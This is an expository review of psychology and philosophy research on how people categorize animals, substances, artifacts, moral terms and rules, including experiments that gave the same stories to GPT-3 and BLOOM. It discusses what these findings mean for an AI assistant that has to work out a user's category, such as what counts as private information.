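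### Animals that come to look and act like something else

Adults have beliefs about an animal's insides, parents and behavior, and these can conflict with visible properties such as shape and texture. Hampton's *Concepts in human adults* reports that people rate a whale as quite a typical fish but seldom classify it as one. For most of the categories he studied, the more typical an item was, the more people included it. The exceptions were biological categories, where people know that some animals look like a kind they don't belong to.

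The psychologist Lance Rips extended this work in 1989 with stories about imaginary animals. In one, toxic waste changes a birdlike creature until it looks and acts like an insect, but its offspring are still birdlike. People judged the changed creature to be more typical of an insect but more likely to be a bird. Psychologists often cite the result as evidence that adults are essentialists.

James Hampton, Zachary Estes and Sabrina Simmons repeated the experiment in 2007 and found much weaker support for that conclusion. On a scale from 1 for the original kind to 10 for the new one, students rated the changed creatures 8.5 for typicality and 4.8 for membership. The membership rating is near the middle mainly because students disagreed with each other. Twelve of the 32 consistently said the creatures had changed kind, and most of the others consistently said they hadn't.

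These students answered questions about both typicality and membership for every creature, which may have encouraged them to treat the two as different. When another 32 students answered only a membership question, 19 said the creatures had changed kind and 8 said they hadn't.

The third experiment asked students directly what each creature was before and after the change. They chose the new kind 84% of the time, even though the offspring still resembled the old one, and 95% of the time when the story left out the offspring. The researchers had expected the direct question to make people more reluctant to say that an animal had changed kind. Answers were almost the same whether the cause was pollution or natural growth, although an essentialist might expect an accident to leave an animal's nature intact.

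Hampton and his colleagues argue that the students gave these answers because they thought such a large change must have affected the creature's inner workings, so the answers don't show that people went by appearance alone. In the first experiment, 10 of the 12 students who said the creatures had changed kind mentioned something deeper than looks and behavior in at least some of their explanations. One student reasoned that a giraffe's behavior depends on its long neck, so a giraffe that loses its neck and behaves differently is more likely to be a camel.

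The stories also changed looks and behavior together, whereas Keil's raccoon only came to look like a skunk. People may therefore put little weight on an animal's looks when they know someone has altered them, and much more on a change that affects its behavior. A simpler possibility is that some students used the name of whatever the creature most resembled, without assuming anything about its insides.

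### What people call water

If people classified substances by their composition, they would call a liquid water when they believed it was H2O, or at least mostly H2O. Malt (1994), in *Water Is Not H2O*, tested this by asking people how much H2O was in various liquids, including some that people call water and some that they don't. Neither the presence of H2O nor its estimated share explained well which liquids people call water. The paper's four experiments involved 159 undergraduates.

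*Teleological Essentialism* (Rose and Nichols, 2019) cites a study by Malt in which people thought that tea was 91% H2O and pool water 81.6%. Yet only pool water counts as water. Malt found that the name also depended on where a liquid comes from and what people use it for.

An essentialist could answer that people say "tea" because it is more informative than "water", and would agree, if asked, that a cup of tea is mostly water. On this view, Malt measured what people call things, which may differ from what they think things really are. This distinction is reasonable, but an AI system that extends a word also has to get the naming right.

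People may also use more than one standard for the same substance. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. In four experiments reported in *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe found that people tend to think this liquid is water in one sense but not in another. Most don't share the intuition of many philosophers that it obviously isn't water. A yes-or-no question doesn't let people express both judgments, and their answer may depend on which sense the question brings to mind.

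### A bee that spins webs

David Rose and Shaun Nichols propose that people classify things largely by purpose, a view called teleological essentialism. They still hold that people believe in a hidden nature, but they identify that nature with what a thing is for. In a preliminary study, 82% of people said that the true purpose of bees is to make honey, pollinate flowers or both. For spiders, 77% said that it is to spin webs, catch insects or both.

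In the first main experiment, participants read about scientists who operated on a bee until it looked like a spider. The scientists removed its wings and antennae, added legs, inserted something for making webs, and trained it to eat insects. Half the participants then read that the animal only spun webs and ate the insects it caught, and the other half read that it only pollinated flowers and made honey. Everyone rated the animal from 1 ("definitely a bee") to 7 ("definitely a spider"). Later experiments described a bee that was given a spider's insides but still looked like a bee, or a newborn bee that was put in a cage full of spiders. The last row of the table comes from Neufeld's *Against Teleological Essentialism*, a critique of the study.

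| What happened to the bee | It makes honey and pollinates | It spins webs and eats insects |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists made it look like a spider | 2.57 | 5.73 |
| Scientists gave it a spider's insides | 1.97 | 5.00 |
| It grew up among spiders | 1.48 | 4.52 |

In every case, what the animal did moved the average rating by about three points on a scale with a six-point range. An animal with a spider's insides still counted as a bee if it made honey. A follow-up, also titled *Teleological Essentialism* (Rose and Nichols, 2020), reported that purpose affected judgments of artifacts and nonliving natural things as well as animals. The artifact result matters because Gelman and others have held that people don't essentialize artifacts.

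Children may reason similarly. *Teleological essentialism across development* reports a study of 40 children aged 4 to 12. The children were more likely to count a bee as a spider if it looked the same but now spun webs. Changing the bee's purpose had about as much effect as changing its looks.

### Purpose as evidence of what is inside

Neufeld offers an essentialist explanation of these results. People know that an animal's nature normally causes its behavior, so they can infer its nature from its behavior. If an animal that used to make honey starts to spin webs, the operation has probably changed something deeper, such as its DNA. Purpose would then be a clue to the category rather than what defines it. Neufeld applies the same reasoning to the students who said that the giraffe had become a camel.

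Neufeld can also explain why people don't usually infer that a thing's nature has changed when its appearance changes. When people know that someone painted stripes on a horse, the stripes are no longer evidence that it is a zebra.

This explanation works well for the second bee experiment. A spider's insides don't necessarily include everything that makes an animal a spider, so participants could take honey-making as a sign that the bee's nature had survived. The explanation works less well for the first experiment. Neufeld argues that the stories don't describe anyone altering the animal's purpose from outside, but in that experiment's story the scientists had inserted a device for making webs. Participants could have attributed the webs to the device, just as they would attribute the stripes to the paint, yet they still gave the web-spinning animal an average rating of 5.73.

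The experiments also don't separate purpose from behavior. People may think bees are for making honey, but bees also actually make it. A bee that was meant to make honey but never managed to would help to distinguish the two, because it would have the purpose without the behavior.

Neufeld suggests testing this more directly by changing an animal's looks, scientific nature and purpose one at a time, and stating that the other two stay the same. If purpose defines the category, an animal with a spider's DNA and looks should still be a bee as long as it makes honey.

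*Are we Teleologically Essentialist?* (Joo and Yousif, 2022) replicated Rose and Nichols's main findings. In two further experiments on living things, internal changes mattered at least as much as changes of purpose. This is good evidence that purpose is one of several things people consider when they categorize animals. The experiments don't settle whether purpose matters in its own right or only as a clue to something else, or whether the findings extend to artifacts.

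### The same stories told to GPT-3 and BLOOM

Because these experiments consist mostly of short texts, researchers can give them to a language model almost unchanged. In *You are what you're for*, Zhang, She and colleagues (2023) did this with two early models, OpenAI's GPT-3 and the open model BLOOM. They first gave the models each condition from ten sets of older studies 50 times and counted how often the answer matched the one most people gave.

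GPT-3's match with the majority human answer ranged from 7%, on studies of animals raised by another species, to 91%, on Hampton, Estes and Simmons's transformed animals. It was 75% on Rose and Nichols's transformed bees. BLOOM's match ranged from 2% to 75%. GPT-3's 91% is less impressive because the animals had changed so completely that Zhang and colleagues treat the case as a control. Matching the majority also doesn't reproduce the split among Hampton's students.

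A follow-up experiment used new stories and a more capable version of GPT-3. The stories covered four animals, four nonliving natural things such as lightning, and four artifacts such as a microwave. In one, scientists try to turn a chicken into a worm. Afterward it looks like a chicken, but it doesn't produce eggs and only helps to decompose organic matter. Changing a thing's purpose raised the probability that GPT-3 would say it had become something new by 80 percentage points, while changing its appearance raised it by 11. For BLOOM, the increases were 15 and 6 points.

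When the stories mentioned composition instead of purpose, changing what the object was made of moved GPT-3's answers by 46 points, and changing its appearance moved them by 26. A final experiment varied all three properties. The table shows the differences between effects on GPT-3's answers, in percentage points.

| Kind of thing | Purpose compared with composition | Composition compared with appearance |
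|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 74 points larger | 14 points larger |
| Living things | 59 points larger | 14 points larger |
| Nonliving natural things | 7 points larger | 43 points larger |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that language alone may be enough to pass on essentialist beliefs, since GPT-3 had never seen an animal. The results show that text can teach a model to look past a described appearance. But the three experiments measure only what GPT-3 relied on and not how closely it resembled people, because the researchers didn't give the new stories to people and took each thing's purpose from GPT-3's own answers.

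GPT-3 may have weighed insides and purpose differently from people. In Joo and Yousif's experiments, people gave an animal's insides at least as much weight as its purpose, whereas GPT-3 gave purpose far more weight than insides. People and GPT-3 were given different stories, so the comparison is only suggestive. A model can agree with people on most of Rose and Nichols's stories and still weigh the properties differently, because in those stories purpose never conflicted with a full description of the insides.

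Both models are many generations old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of these experiments on current models. A useful repeat would give people and models the same stories, covering every combination of shape, insides and purpose.

### What an AI system needs to know before it extends a category

The evidence suggests that the deciding property depends on the kind of thing being categorized. For animals, adults mainly look for signs of an inner change. They discount an animal's appearance when they know someone has altered it, but many give weight to a change in its behavior. For substances, composition matters, but so do source and use. For artifacts, purpose is probably the deciding property, and a child who extends "dax" by shape may be using shape as the most visible sign of purpose. An AI system therefore has to know what kind of thing a category covers before it can decide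 which similarities count.

An assistant also has to know what the person wants the category for. Hampton notes that a green bean is botanically a fruit, because it develops from the flower's ovary and contains the seeds. A botanist would want an assistant to leave green beans off a list of vegetables, but a cook would want them included.

Citing an expert may not persuade the cook. In research by Hampton and Claire Simmons, people were seldom willing to give up their own classification when an expert disagreed. In another study Hampton describes, people deciding whether a genetically modified salmon was still a salmon deferred to biologists and, to a lesser extent, to shoppers. Some of this deference may be ordinary conformity, since shoppers have no special knowledge of what makes a fish a salmon.

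An AI system can't learn which property matters from ordinary examples, because they usually have all the properties. The user's three examples of private information all have a familiar format, concern one individual, and are meant for only a few people to use. To find out which of these properties makes something private, the assistant could ask whether an electrician's own cell phone number is private if they advertise it to customers, and whether the company's switchboard number is private.

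| What makes something private | Electrician's advertised number | Switchboard number |
|---|---|---|
| Its format | Private | Private |
| It concerns one individual | Private | Not private |
| It is meant for only a few people | Not private | Not private |

If the user says the electrician's number isn't private, only the last meaning is left. If the user says it is, their answer about the switchboard number distinguishes between the other two. Ten more home addresses would leave all three meanings possible. A user who weighs several properties together would have to be asked more questions, but these should also be about cases where the properties conflict.

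## How far people agree with one another and with themselves

When an assistant asks a user whether an electrician's advertised number is private, the answer is a good guide only if the user would say the same thing next week, and it is a good guide to other people's reports only if those people would agree. Psychologists have measured both kinds of agreement and found that they depend heavily on whether the case is clear or borderline.

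### Items near the boundary

McCloskey and Glucksberg's bookends example comes from *Natural categories*, in which 30 students judged whether each of 540 items belonged to a category, then did so again a few weeks later. They were consistent on clear cases, but on moderately typical items they often disagreed with one another and with their own earlier answers. Noba reports that people reversed their answers on borderline items up to 22% of the time.

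Borderline items are also common. When James Hampton collected membership judgments in 1979, people just barely counted sinks as kitchen utensils and just barely excluded sponges. They narrowly accepted seaweed as a vegetable and narrowly rejected tomatoes and gourds. Hampton found no gap in the judgments separating members from nonmembers.

The disagreement follows a pattern. Hampton (1998), in *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, reanalyzed McCloskey and Glucksberg's data for 482 of the items. On 324 of them, between 5% and 95% of the answers were "yes". Typicality ratings from a separate group of students predicted the share of "yes" answers well:

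- Share who say yes = Φ(0.57*t* − 2.91)

Here *t* is the item's typicality on a scale from 1 to 10, adjusted for differences between categories, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. By this formula, about 12% of people accept an item rated 3, 48% accept one rated 5, 86% accept one rated 7, and 99% accept one rated 9.

The formula accounts for about 86% of the variation between items. Thirty-six items fell well off the curve, many for recognizable reasons. Fewer people called a refrigerator furniture than its typicality suggested, perhaps because they thought of it as an appliance. Orange juice seemed fairly typical of fruit, but people seldom called it a fruit.

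Hampton and his students found that people's answers were no more consistent over time when they could say that they weren't sure. One group could answer only "yes" or "no", and another had a third option for doubtful cases. When they repeated the task two weeks later, both groups changed their answers equally often, although the researchers had expected the second group to mark the same items as doubtful. People don't seem to have a fixed boundary or a fixed list of borderline cases, so an assistant can't rely on a user to identify the uncertain cases once and for all.

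### Passing thoughts and lasting differences

Two people may disagree because they have different concepts, or because different things came to mind when they answered. Koriat and Sorka (2015) develop the second explanation in *The construction of categorization judgments*. They asked nine people what they would consider in deciding whether an egg is an animal. Some thought of the DNA in eggs, or of vegans, who won't eat them. Others thought that eggs can't breathe, or that Jewish dietary law doesn't class them as meat.

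On this account, people with similar backgrounds share a large pool of such clues. Each time they decide, they draw a few and choose the answer that most of those clues support. The table shows what happens if a person draws seven clues at random. It leaves out a shortcut in Koriat and Sorka's version, in which people stop early if three clues in a row agree.

| Clues in the pool that favor "yes" | Chance of answering "yes" | Chance that two separate answers differ |
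|---|---|---|
| 55% | 61% | 48% |
| 70% | 87% | 22% |
| 90% | 99.7% | 0.5% |

The last column applies equally to two people and to one person asked twice, because everyone draws from the same pool. This would explain why the items McCloskey and Glucksberg's students disagreed about were also the ones on which individual students changed their minds.

The account also predicts that people who give the minority answer will tend to feel less sure, because their evidence will usually be mixed. If 70% of the clues favor "yes", at least six of the seven drawn will favor it 33% of the time, but at least six will favor "no" only 0.4% of the time. Koriat and Sorka found that people gave minority answers more slowly and with less confidence. The same was true of the answers a person gave less often when asked the same question repeatedly. If a user hesitates before saying that a running route isn't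 private, the assistant has some reason to doubt that the user would give the same answer later.

But chance thoughts can't explain all disagreement. Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, looked for lasting differences in what people mean by common nouns. They gave 1,799 Americans questions such as whether a finch is more like a whale or a penguin. Half answered about animals and half about politicians. Each person answered 36 questions about a single animal or politician, then answered them all again.

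When asked the same question twice, people gave the same answer 88% of the time. Marti and colleagues used this figure to estimate how much of the disagreement between people was noise, then sorted people into groups whose answers were more alike than noise would explain. With about 100 people for each word, they found 5 to 13 groups for the animals and 9 to 19 for the politicians. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was between 14% and 70% for animals and between 13% and 33% for politicians.

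A larger sample would probably contain more groups. To estimate how many, Marti and colleagues used a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If a sample contains four groups with one member and two groups with two members, the basic formula adds 4² / (2 × 2) = 4 unseen groups. They conclude that a common noun has at least 10 to 30 variants of meaning in the population.

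The exact numbers should be read with caution. People answered each question twice in one sitting, so they may have remembered their first answers. If so, the 88% is too high, and the analysis counted some passing variation as lasting differences. Marti and colleagues also report that two people agreed only 50% of the time on average, and as little as 33% for one word. These figures can't be simple percentages of matching answers, because even random answers to a two-option question match about half the time.

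More importantly, the questions measured similarity, not category membership. Two people can disagree about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale and still agree that it is a bird. A second experiment, in which 1,000 people judged features, didn't measure membership either. Nearly everyone said that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people were divided about whether seals are graceful. The study is good evidence that people attach different ideas to the same word, but it doesn't show how often those differences change what people include in the category.

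The participants were mostly unaware of this variation. For each question, they also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them. They guessed about two thirds almost regardless of the true number, even when hardly anyone agreed, and guessed higher only for answers that more than about 80% of people shared. So if a user tells an assistant that anyone would consider a running route private, that is weak evidence of what other people think.

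When people disagree, it matters in practice whether each person's own answer is stable. Suppose 60% of people say a running route is private. If every person has a 60% chance of saying so on any given day, knowing a user's answer barely helps predict their next one, and the two will match only 52% of the time. If 60% of people always say yes and the rest always say no, asking a user once is enough to know how they will answer later. A survey that asks each person once can't distinguish these situations. Researchers have to ask the same people again, preferably after those people have forgotten their first answers.

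### When clear cases become rare

People's answers can also drift in a consistent direction. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed students 1,000 dots, one at a time, that ranged from very purple to very blue. The students said whether each dot was blue. Half of the first 200 dots came from the blue end of the range. For some students, the share of blue dots then fell in steps to 6%. By the end, these students were calling dots blue that they had earlier called not blue. Students who kept seeing equal numbers of blue and purple dots showed no such change.

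The effect appeared even when the researchers told students that blue dots would become less common, and even when the drop was sudden. It also persisted when they asked students to stay consistent and offered $10 to the five most consistent, although the estimated effect was about 30% smaller in that group than among students given no such instruction. When blue dots became more common instead, students called fewer of the in-between dots blue.

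Levari and colleagues found the same widening with more complex categories. As threatening faces became rarer, students judged more of the neutral faces to be threatening. In another experiment, people playing the role of an ethics board read 240 research proposals and rejected more of the ambiguous ones as clearly unethical proposals became rarer.

One explanation is that people judge each item against others they saw recently. After a long run of purple dots, a bluish-purple one stands out. Albrecht and Spektor (2025), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, cite a follow-up by Levari that supports this explanation. The effect shrank or disappeared when the rare category also included more extreme examples, so that the in-between items no longer stood out. They also cite research that found the effect in judgments of women's body size but not men's, which comparison with recent items can't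 easily explain.

Rarity doesn't always widen a category. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) point out that people searching a scene usually miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, and become less willing to call an ambiguous item a target. Albrecht and Spektor trained a very small neural network on labeled examples in which one category became rare, and the network assigned too many items to the common category. The direction of drift therefore depends on the task and on who or what is doing it.

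A label that people apply over months or years may not mean the same thing throughout. Suppose that moderators review 1,000 comments a month. In January, 300 are clearly abusive and 200 are borderline, and the moderators label all of the clearly abusive comments and a quarter of the borderline ones as abusive, for a total of 350. In December, only 50 are clearly abusive and 200 are still borderline, but the moderators now label 60% of the borderline comments as abusive, along with all of the clearly abusive ones, for a total of 170. Clear abuse has fallen by 83%, but the number of comments labeled abusive has fallen by only 51%. An AI system trained on the December labels would also learn a broader category than one trained on the January labels. Having the moderators relabel some of January's comments in December would reveal the change.

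Such a change isn't always a mistake. Levari and colleagues observe that a shopper should relax the standard for a ripe banana when yellow ones run out, but a police officer shouldn't start treating jaywalking as assault because violent crime has fallen. People might endorse the wider category in the first case and reject it in the second. If the report-writing assistant reliably removes home addresses and medical results, its user will seldom see them in a draft and may begin to see the company's switchboard number as private. The user may regard the change as a higher standard of care, or may be annoyed to find that last year's reports included the number without any trouble.

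### Cultures and communities

McCloskey and Glucksberg tested students at Princeton, Levari and colleagues tested students at Harvard, and Marti and colleagues recruited only people in the United States. Hampton warns that results from university students, who are highly educated, may not hold for everyone.

People differ in how broad their everyday categories are. According to Noba, North Americans tend to call things in nature "tree", "fish" or "bird", while people in less industrialized societies more often use specific words such as "elm", "trout" or "finch". Expertise also makes people's categories more specific, so birdwatchers see sparrows where others see birds. How specific a person's usual categories are affects how far they are likely to extend a new word from a single example.

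Essentialist beliefs about animals vary much less. Gelman's review reports that studies around the world consistently find them, even though children's experience of animals differs greatly from place to place. Essentialist beliefs about groups of people vary far more. The table gives some of the findings about children from the review.

| Where | What researchers found |
|---|---|
| Madagascar | Vezo children tended to treat being Vezo or Karany as part of a person's nature, though Vezo adults define these groups by work and religion. They typically didn't do so for the Vezo and the Masikoro. |
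| United States and Israel | Essentialism about race increased with age in the United States and decreased in Israel. |
| Northern Ireland | Children aged 8 to 10 essentialized being Catholic or Protestant, but mainly if they attended religiously segregated schools. |
| Massachusetts and Hawai'i | Essentialism about race increased between the ages of 4 and 11 in Massachusetts but not in Hawai'i. |
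| Urban and rural United States | Essentialism about gender decreased with age in urban communities but stayed high in rural ones, even within one state. |

Contact between groups may explain some of these differences, because Hawai'i is more diverse than Massachusetts and integrated schools bring children together. Gelman describes a study of Jewish and Arab children in Israel in which those at integrated schools became less essentialist with age, even as they became more aware of ethnicity.

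An average over all these communities would describe none of them well. An AI system's prediction of whether people will accept that a child adopted into another religious group now belongs to it may have to depend on the country, the town and the school. This information should matter much less for predicting whether people will say a raccoon is still a raccoon after surgery.

### Judgments people might take back

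A person's own judgments sometimes conflict. Hampton found in 1982 that people will agree that a car seat is a kind of chair and that a chair is a kind of furniture, yet deny that a car seat is furniture. These answers can't all be right if each category falls entirely within the next. Nearly everyone names chairs when listing furniture, so doubt about whether chairs are furniture doesn't explain the conflict. Hampton's explanation is that people answer each question by comparing the features of the two things. On this account, a car seat shares enough features with a chair, and a chair with other furniture, but a car seat doesn't share enough with other furniture.

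Hampton and Martin Jönsson found a related inconsistency. People thought it more likely that all sofas have backrests than that all uncomfortable handmade sofas do, although the first statement can't be true unless the second is. Neither putting the sentences side by side nor using wording such as "every single sofa" removed the error. It became less common only in a final version, in which people marked each sentence of a pair as true or false and some of the other pairs contained a real difference.

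That result suggests that people sometimes correct such judgments when the task makes the conflict easy to see. But they can see the conflict without knowing which judgment to give up. Someone could decide that car seats are furniture, that they aren't chairs, or that only some chairs are furniture. The user who wants private information removed may face the same choice. They might agree that phone numbers are private and that the switchboard number is a phone number, but not that the switchboard number is private. An assistant that reasons strictly from the first two statements will remove the number and can defend the removal with the user's own words. The user may accept that argument, but seems at least as likely to reply that they never meant all phone numbers.

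Other judgments rest on factual mistakes. Gelman cites a survey in which most Americans agreed that two people of the same race are always more genetically similar than two people of different races. This is false, because people vary as much within racial categories as between them. Essentialism can also lead people to see caste as natural and unchangeable, when it is a social arrangement with a long history.

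Social position may influence such beliefs. In India, adults from the high-status Brahmin caste held more essentialist beliefs about caste than low-status Dalits did. But higher status doesn't always go with stronger essentialism. In the United States, several studies have found more essentialism about race among Black children aged about five to seven than among White children.

The way people talk about a group can also encourage these beliefs. A generic sentence, such as "girls like pink", describes a category as a whole rather than particular members. *How generic language shapes the development of social thought* (Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie, 2025) reviews experiments in which children saw a picture book about an invented group called Zarpies. Some children heard generic sentences such as "Zarpies are scared of ladybugs", and others heard the same things about "this Zarpie". Those who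 heard the generic sentences were more likely to think that such traits were inborn, common to all Zarpies and impossible to change. Adults showed the effect too, and it lasted at least several days.

The form of a sentence seems to affect children more than its message. Children who heard that Zarpies have striped hair because they are taught to paint it essentialized the group more than children who heard the same explanation about individual Zarpies. Parents who used more generic sentences about gender had children with more essentialist views of gender, even when the researchers counted only sentences that contradicted stereotypes, such as "girls play football". The findings about parents are correlations, so something else about these families could explain them, but in the Zarpies experiments the researchers decided which sentences each child heard.

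People might withdraw a judgment about race or caste if they learned that it depended on a false belief or on the wording of a sentence. None of these studies told participants this and then asked them again. The studies identify judgments that people have good reason to withdraw, but they don't show how many people would.

### When an expert disagrees

People might also revise a judgment because someone else knows more, but this makes sense only if they think the question has a right answer. In 1995, Charles Kalish tested whether they think so. In Hampton's version of the task, George says that an animal in a zoo is a possum and John says it isn't. Participants decide whether one of them must be wrong or it could be a matter of opinion.

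In his later review, Hampton says people tended to think one of the two must be right, especially about living things. But in his 1998 paper, he says Kalish found no clear evidence that people think a rule decides membership for either living things or artifacts. The two descriptions are compatible if more people said one must be right about living things than about artifacts, but did not say so consistently about either.

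Believing that a classification question has a right answer doesn't necessarily make people defer to experts. In Simmons and Hampton's research, people who considered category membership a matter of fact also tended to consider it all or nothing, but neither belief predicted their willingness to accept an expert's classification. This fits Nick Braisby's suggestion, from his study of the genetically modified salmon, that some deference is ordinary conformity.

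People sometimes have good reason not to defer to experts. As Marti and colleagues recount, the US Supreme Court decided in 1893 that tomatoes were vegetables under a tax law. The court went by how people normally use the word, even though botanists class tomatoes as fruit. A botanist's account of what a tomato is would not have settled which meaning the law should use. Even when an AI system persuades people by citing an expert, they may only be deferring to the expert and not endorsing the answer.

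### Forecasting what people will accept

These findings let us predict judgments about clear cases confidently. Nearly everyone will agree that a home address is private, and they will say the same next month. If an assistant leaves one in the report, it can expect almost any user to object.

In borderline cases, a single predicted answer overstates how much people agree. If 60% of people would accept the removal of the running route, predicting that a user will accept it is wrong for 40% of users. Predicting a 60% chance of acceptance is more accurate, and it lets the assistant see that it may be worth asking the user. The same disagreement limits how closely any AI system can match people's answers.

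The forecast should specify whose answers it describes and when they gave them, because communities differ and standards change over time. It should also be less certain than the figures for people's own judgments. Hampton's formula, for example, predicts what share of people will place something in a category when nobody has suggested an answer. An assistant's reason for removing the route might bring most users to the same view, or it might persuade some and irritate others.

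## From animals and tools to rules and moral terms

Most of the experiments so far used animals, artifacts, foods and invented objects. Arguments about what an AI system should have done more often concern words such as "harm", "honest" and "private". People may extend these words in the same way as "bird" or "furniture", but a moral word can also set a standard, and many of the things people usually describe with the word can fall short of it. Moral words also tend to appear in rules and instructions, which someone wrote for a reason. Researchers have studied both complications, though mostly with words that are less disputed than "harm".

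### A scientist in one sense but not in another

A researcher has a doctorate and a laboratory, but publishes whatever results her sponsor wants. Many people would say that she is a scientist in one sense, but not really a scientist. Knobe, Prasada and Newman (2013), in *Dual character concepts and the normative dimension of conceptual representation*, argue that concepts like "scientist" have two criteria for membership. One is a set of concrete features, such as running experiments and publishing papers. The other is the value those features ought to serve, such as the impartial search for truth. In their experiments, people judged that something with the right features but without the value was a member in one sense and not in another. The experiments also covered art, criminal, teacher, rock music, mother and love.

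*Jack is a True Scientist* describes the value more specifically, as a commitment to fulfilling an idealized function. This resembles the idea that people classify bees and spiders by purpose, except that a scientist can choose to abandon the purpose.

Phillips and Plunkett (2023) doubt that these concepts form a special class. Much of the evidence for such a class consists of sentences that people find natural, such as saying that someone is clearly a scientist in one sense but ultimately isn't one. After three studies, Phillips and Plunkett conclude that more general features of language use probably explain these patterns better. For example, people can say that a soggy sandwich isn't really a sandwich and mean only that it's a bad one.

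If Phillips and Plunkett are right, "she isn't a true scientist" may be a criticism rather than a claim about whether she belongs in the category. An AI system would still have to tell the two uses apart. Someone who asks for a list of the scientists who worked on a drug wants her included, but if they ask whether a real scientist has checked the drug, they probably don't want her to count.

### The fastest cheetah

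Ideals can influence animal categories too. Foster-Hanson and Rhodes, in *Is the most representative skunk the average or the stinkiest?*, showed 152 children and adults eight kinds of animal, each as a row of five. The cheetahs were ordered from slowest to fastest, and the skunks from least to most stinky. Some participants chose one animal of each kind for a book that would teach a visitor from another planet. Children aged five and six tended to choose extreme animals, such as the fastest cheetah, while adults chose animals nearer the middle.

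The researchers also asked whether another cheetah would share a new property with the fastest cheetah or with the average one. The youngest children chose the fastest 65% of the time, while adults chose it 10% of the time. In a second study, people picked the "real cheetah-y cheetah", and their choices changed similarly with age.

Adults also favor ideals when they know what a feature does. In a third study, Foster-Hanson and Rhodes invented animals such as "tulvers", whose snouts varied in length. When people didn't know what the snout did, every age group chose a tulver near the middle. When they learned that a longer snout helped tulvers get food, every age group shifted toward longer snouts. For half of the invented animals, less of the feature was more useful, so a general preference for bigger features can't explain the result.

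Adults therefore seem to use ideals when they know what a feature is for but have little experience of how members vary. However, Kim and Murphy, cited by Foster-Hanson and Rhodes, found that adults preferred average examples over ideal ones even in categories organized around a goal. Kim and Murphy suspect that some people asked for "the best example" think they are being asked which member is best.

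### What an average of past cases leaves out

Suppose an assistant learns what an honest progress report is from three reports that people called honest. Each project had ten known problems, and the reports disclosed five, six and seven of them. One new report discloses three problems and another discloses all ten.

The past reports disclosed six problems on average. The evasive report discloses three, which is 3 away from this average, and the complete report discloses everything, which is 4 away, so the evasive report is the better example of honesty under the prototype rule. The exemplar rule gives the same result. If *c* is 1, the evasive report has a summed similarity of 0.20 to the past reports, compared with 0.07 for the complete report.

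Examples of dishonest reports would help. If the assistant had also seen reports that disclosed zero, one and two problems, and knew that people called them dishonest, the exemplar rule would give the complete report a 99% chance of being honest and the evasive one a 27% chance. But the assistant could still misjudge a report that discloses ten trivial problems and hides an eleventh that will make the project fail. None of the past reports did this, and counting disclosures won't reveal it. To recognize that report as dishonest, the assistant would have to know that people disclose problems so that readers can judge the state of the project.

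### A rule's words and its purpose

In 1958 the legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Lon Fuller argued about a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Hart thought the words alone settle clear cases, so the rule plainly bans cars even if we may disagree about roller skates. Fuller replied with the example of a working World War II truck that local people want to put on a pedestal as a memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but Fuller thought we can't decide whether the rule bans it without asking what the rule is for.

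Experiments separate the two considerations with cases in which they conflict. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025) wrote the cases in the table for *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*. The cases concern a restaurant that bans dogs to stop pets from disturbing customers.

| What happens | Against the rule's words? | Against its purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| A customer brings a noisy dog | Yes | Yes |
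| A customer with a disability brings a well-behaved service dog | Yes | No |
| A customer brings a squawking parrot | No | Yes |
| A customer has lunch with a friend | No | No |

Two hundred volunteers judged cases like these under four other rules. The estimated chance that a volunteer would see a violation was 62% if an action went against only the rule's words and 22% if it went against only the rule's purpose. The words counted for more, but the purpose also mattered.

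The balance depends on what else people have to judge. In a follow-up with 364 people, those who weren't asked about moral blame rated the two kinds of conflict almost equally, at 3.46 out of 7 for the words and 3.54 for the purpose. Those who also rated the person's moral blame gave 4.58 and 3.45. Once people could express moral criticism separately, they apparently relied more on the rule's words when answering the question about the rule. Similarly, a user might say that an assistant broke an instruction if that is the only way to complain, but judge differently if also asked whether the assistant acted badly.

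*Comparative judgement for experimental philosophy* reports a study in which people compared pairs of possible vehicles. Some chose the better example of a vehicle, some the worse violation of a "no vehicles in the park" sign, and some the bigger nuisance in a park. Both the meaning of the words and the intention behind the rule influenced which violation people thought was worse.

*Coordination and expertise foster legal textualism* (Hannikainen, 2022) reports that following a rule's words was the dominant tendency across 15 countries. The strength of this tendency varied markedly because people's moral views of an action affected their judgments more in some countries than in others. Legal experts followed the words more closely than laypeople did. In a game, giving two players an incentive to match each other's answers without communicating also made them follow the literal meaning more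 closely.

If 90% of people read a rule's words the same way, two people who follow the words will reach the same verdict 82% of the time. If people divide 60 to 40 over what the rule's purpose requires, two people who follow the purpose will agree only 52% of the time. An instruction that many assistants and colleagues apply separately may therefore work better when everyone takes it literally, even if this gives a worse answer in some cases.

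Time to think also leads people to give more weight to a rule's words and less to its purpose. Nunes and colleagues describe an experiment by Flanagan and colleagues (2023) in which some people had to answer within 4 seconds and others had to wait 15 seconds. Going against a rule's words raised the chance that people would see a violation by 48 percentage points when they answered quickly and 66 points when they waited. The effect of going against the rule's purpose fell from 39 points to 24. Kneer and colleagues found that delay made no such difference to judgments about knowledge, but that stability may not extend to rules.

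### What the words cover

Someone who follows a rule's words still has to decide what those words cover. Judges often consult dictionaries or search large collections of text to see how people use a word. In *Testing Ordinary Meaning*, Tobia (2020) examined whether these methods give the same answers as ordinary judgment.

In the first experiment, 206 people classified ten things, including a bus, a bicycle and an airplane. One group said whether each was a vehicle. The other groups received either a dictionary definition of "vehicle" or data on how news articles use the word, such as the words that most often appear near it. To stop these groups from relying on what they already knew, Tobia replaced "vehicle" with the invented word "ailac".

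Only about half of the people with usage data said a bus was an ailac. Most of them also excluded bicycles, airplanes and golf carts, which most people consider vehicles. The dictionary definition worked better for these items, but in a later experiment it led people to include things that ordinary judgment excludes, such as roller skates.

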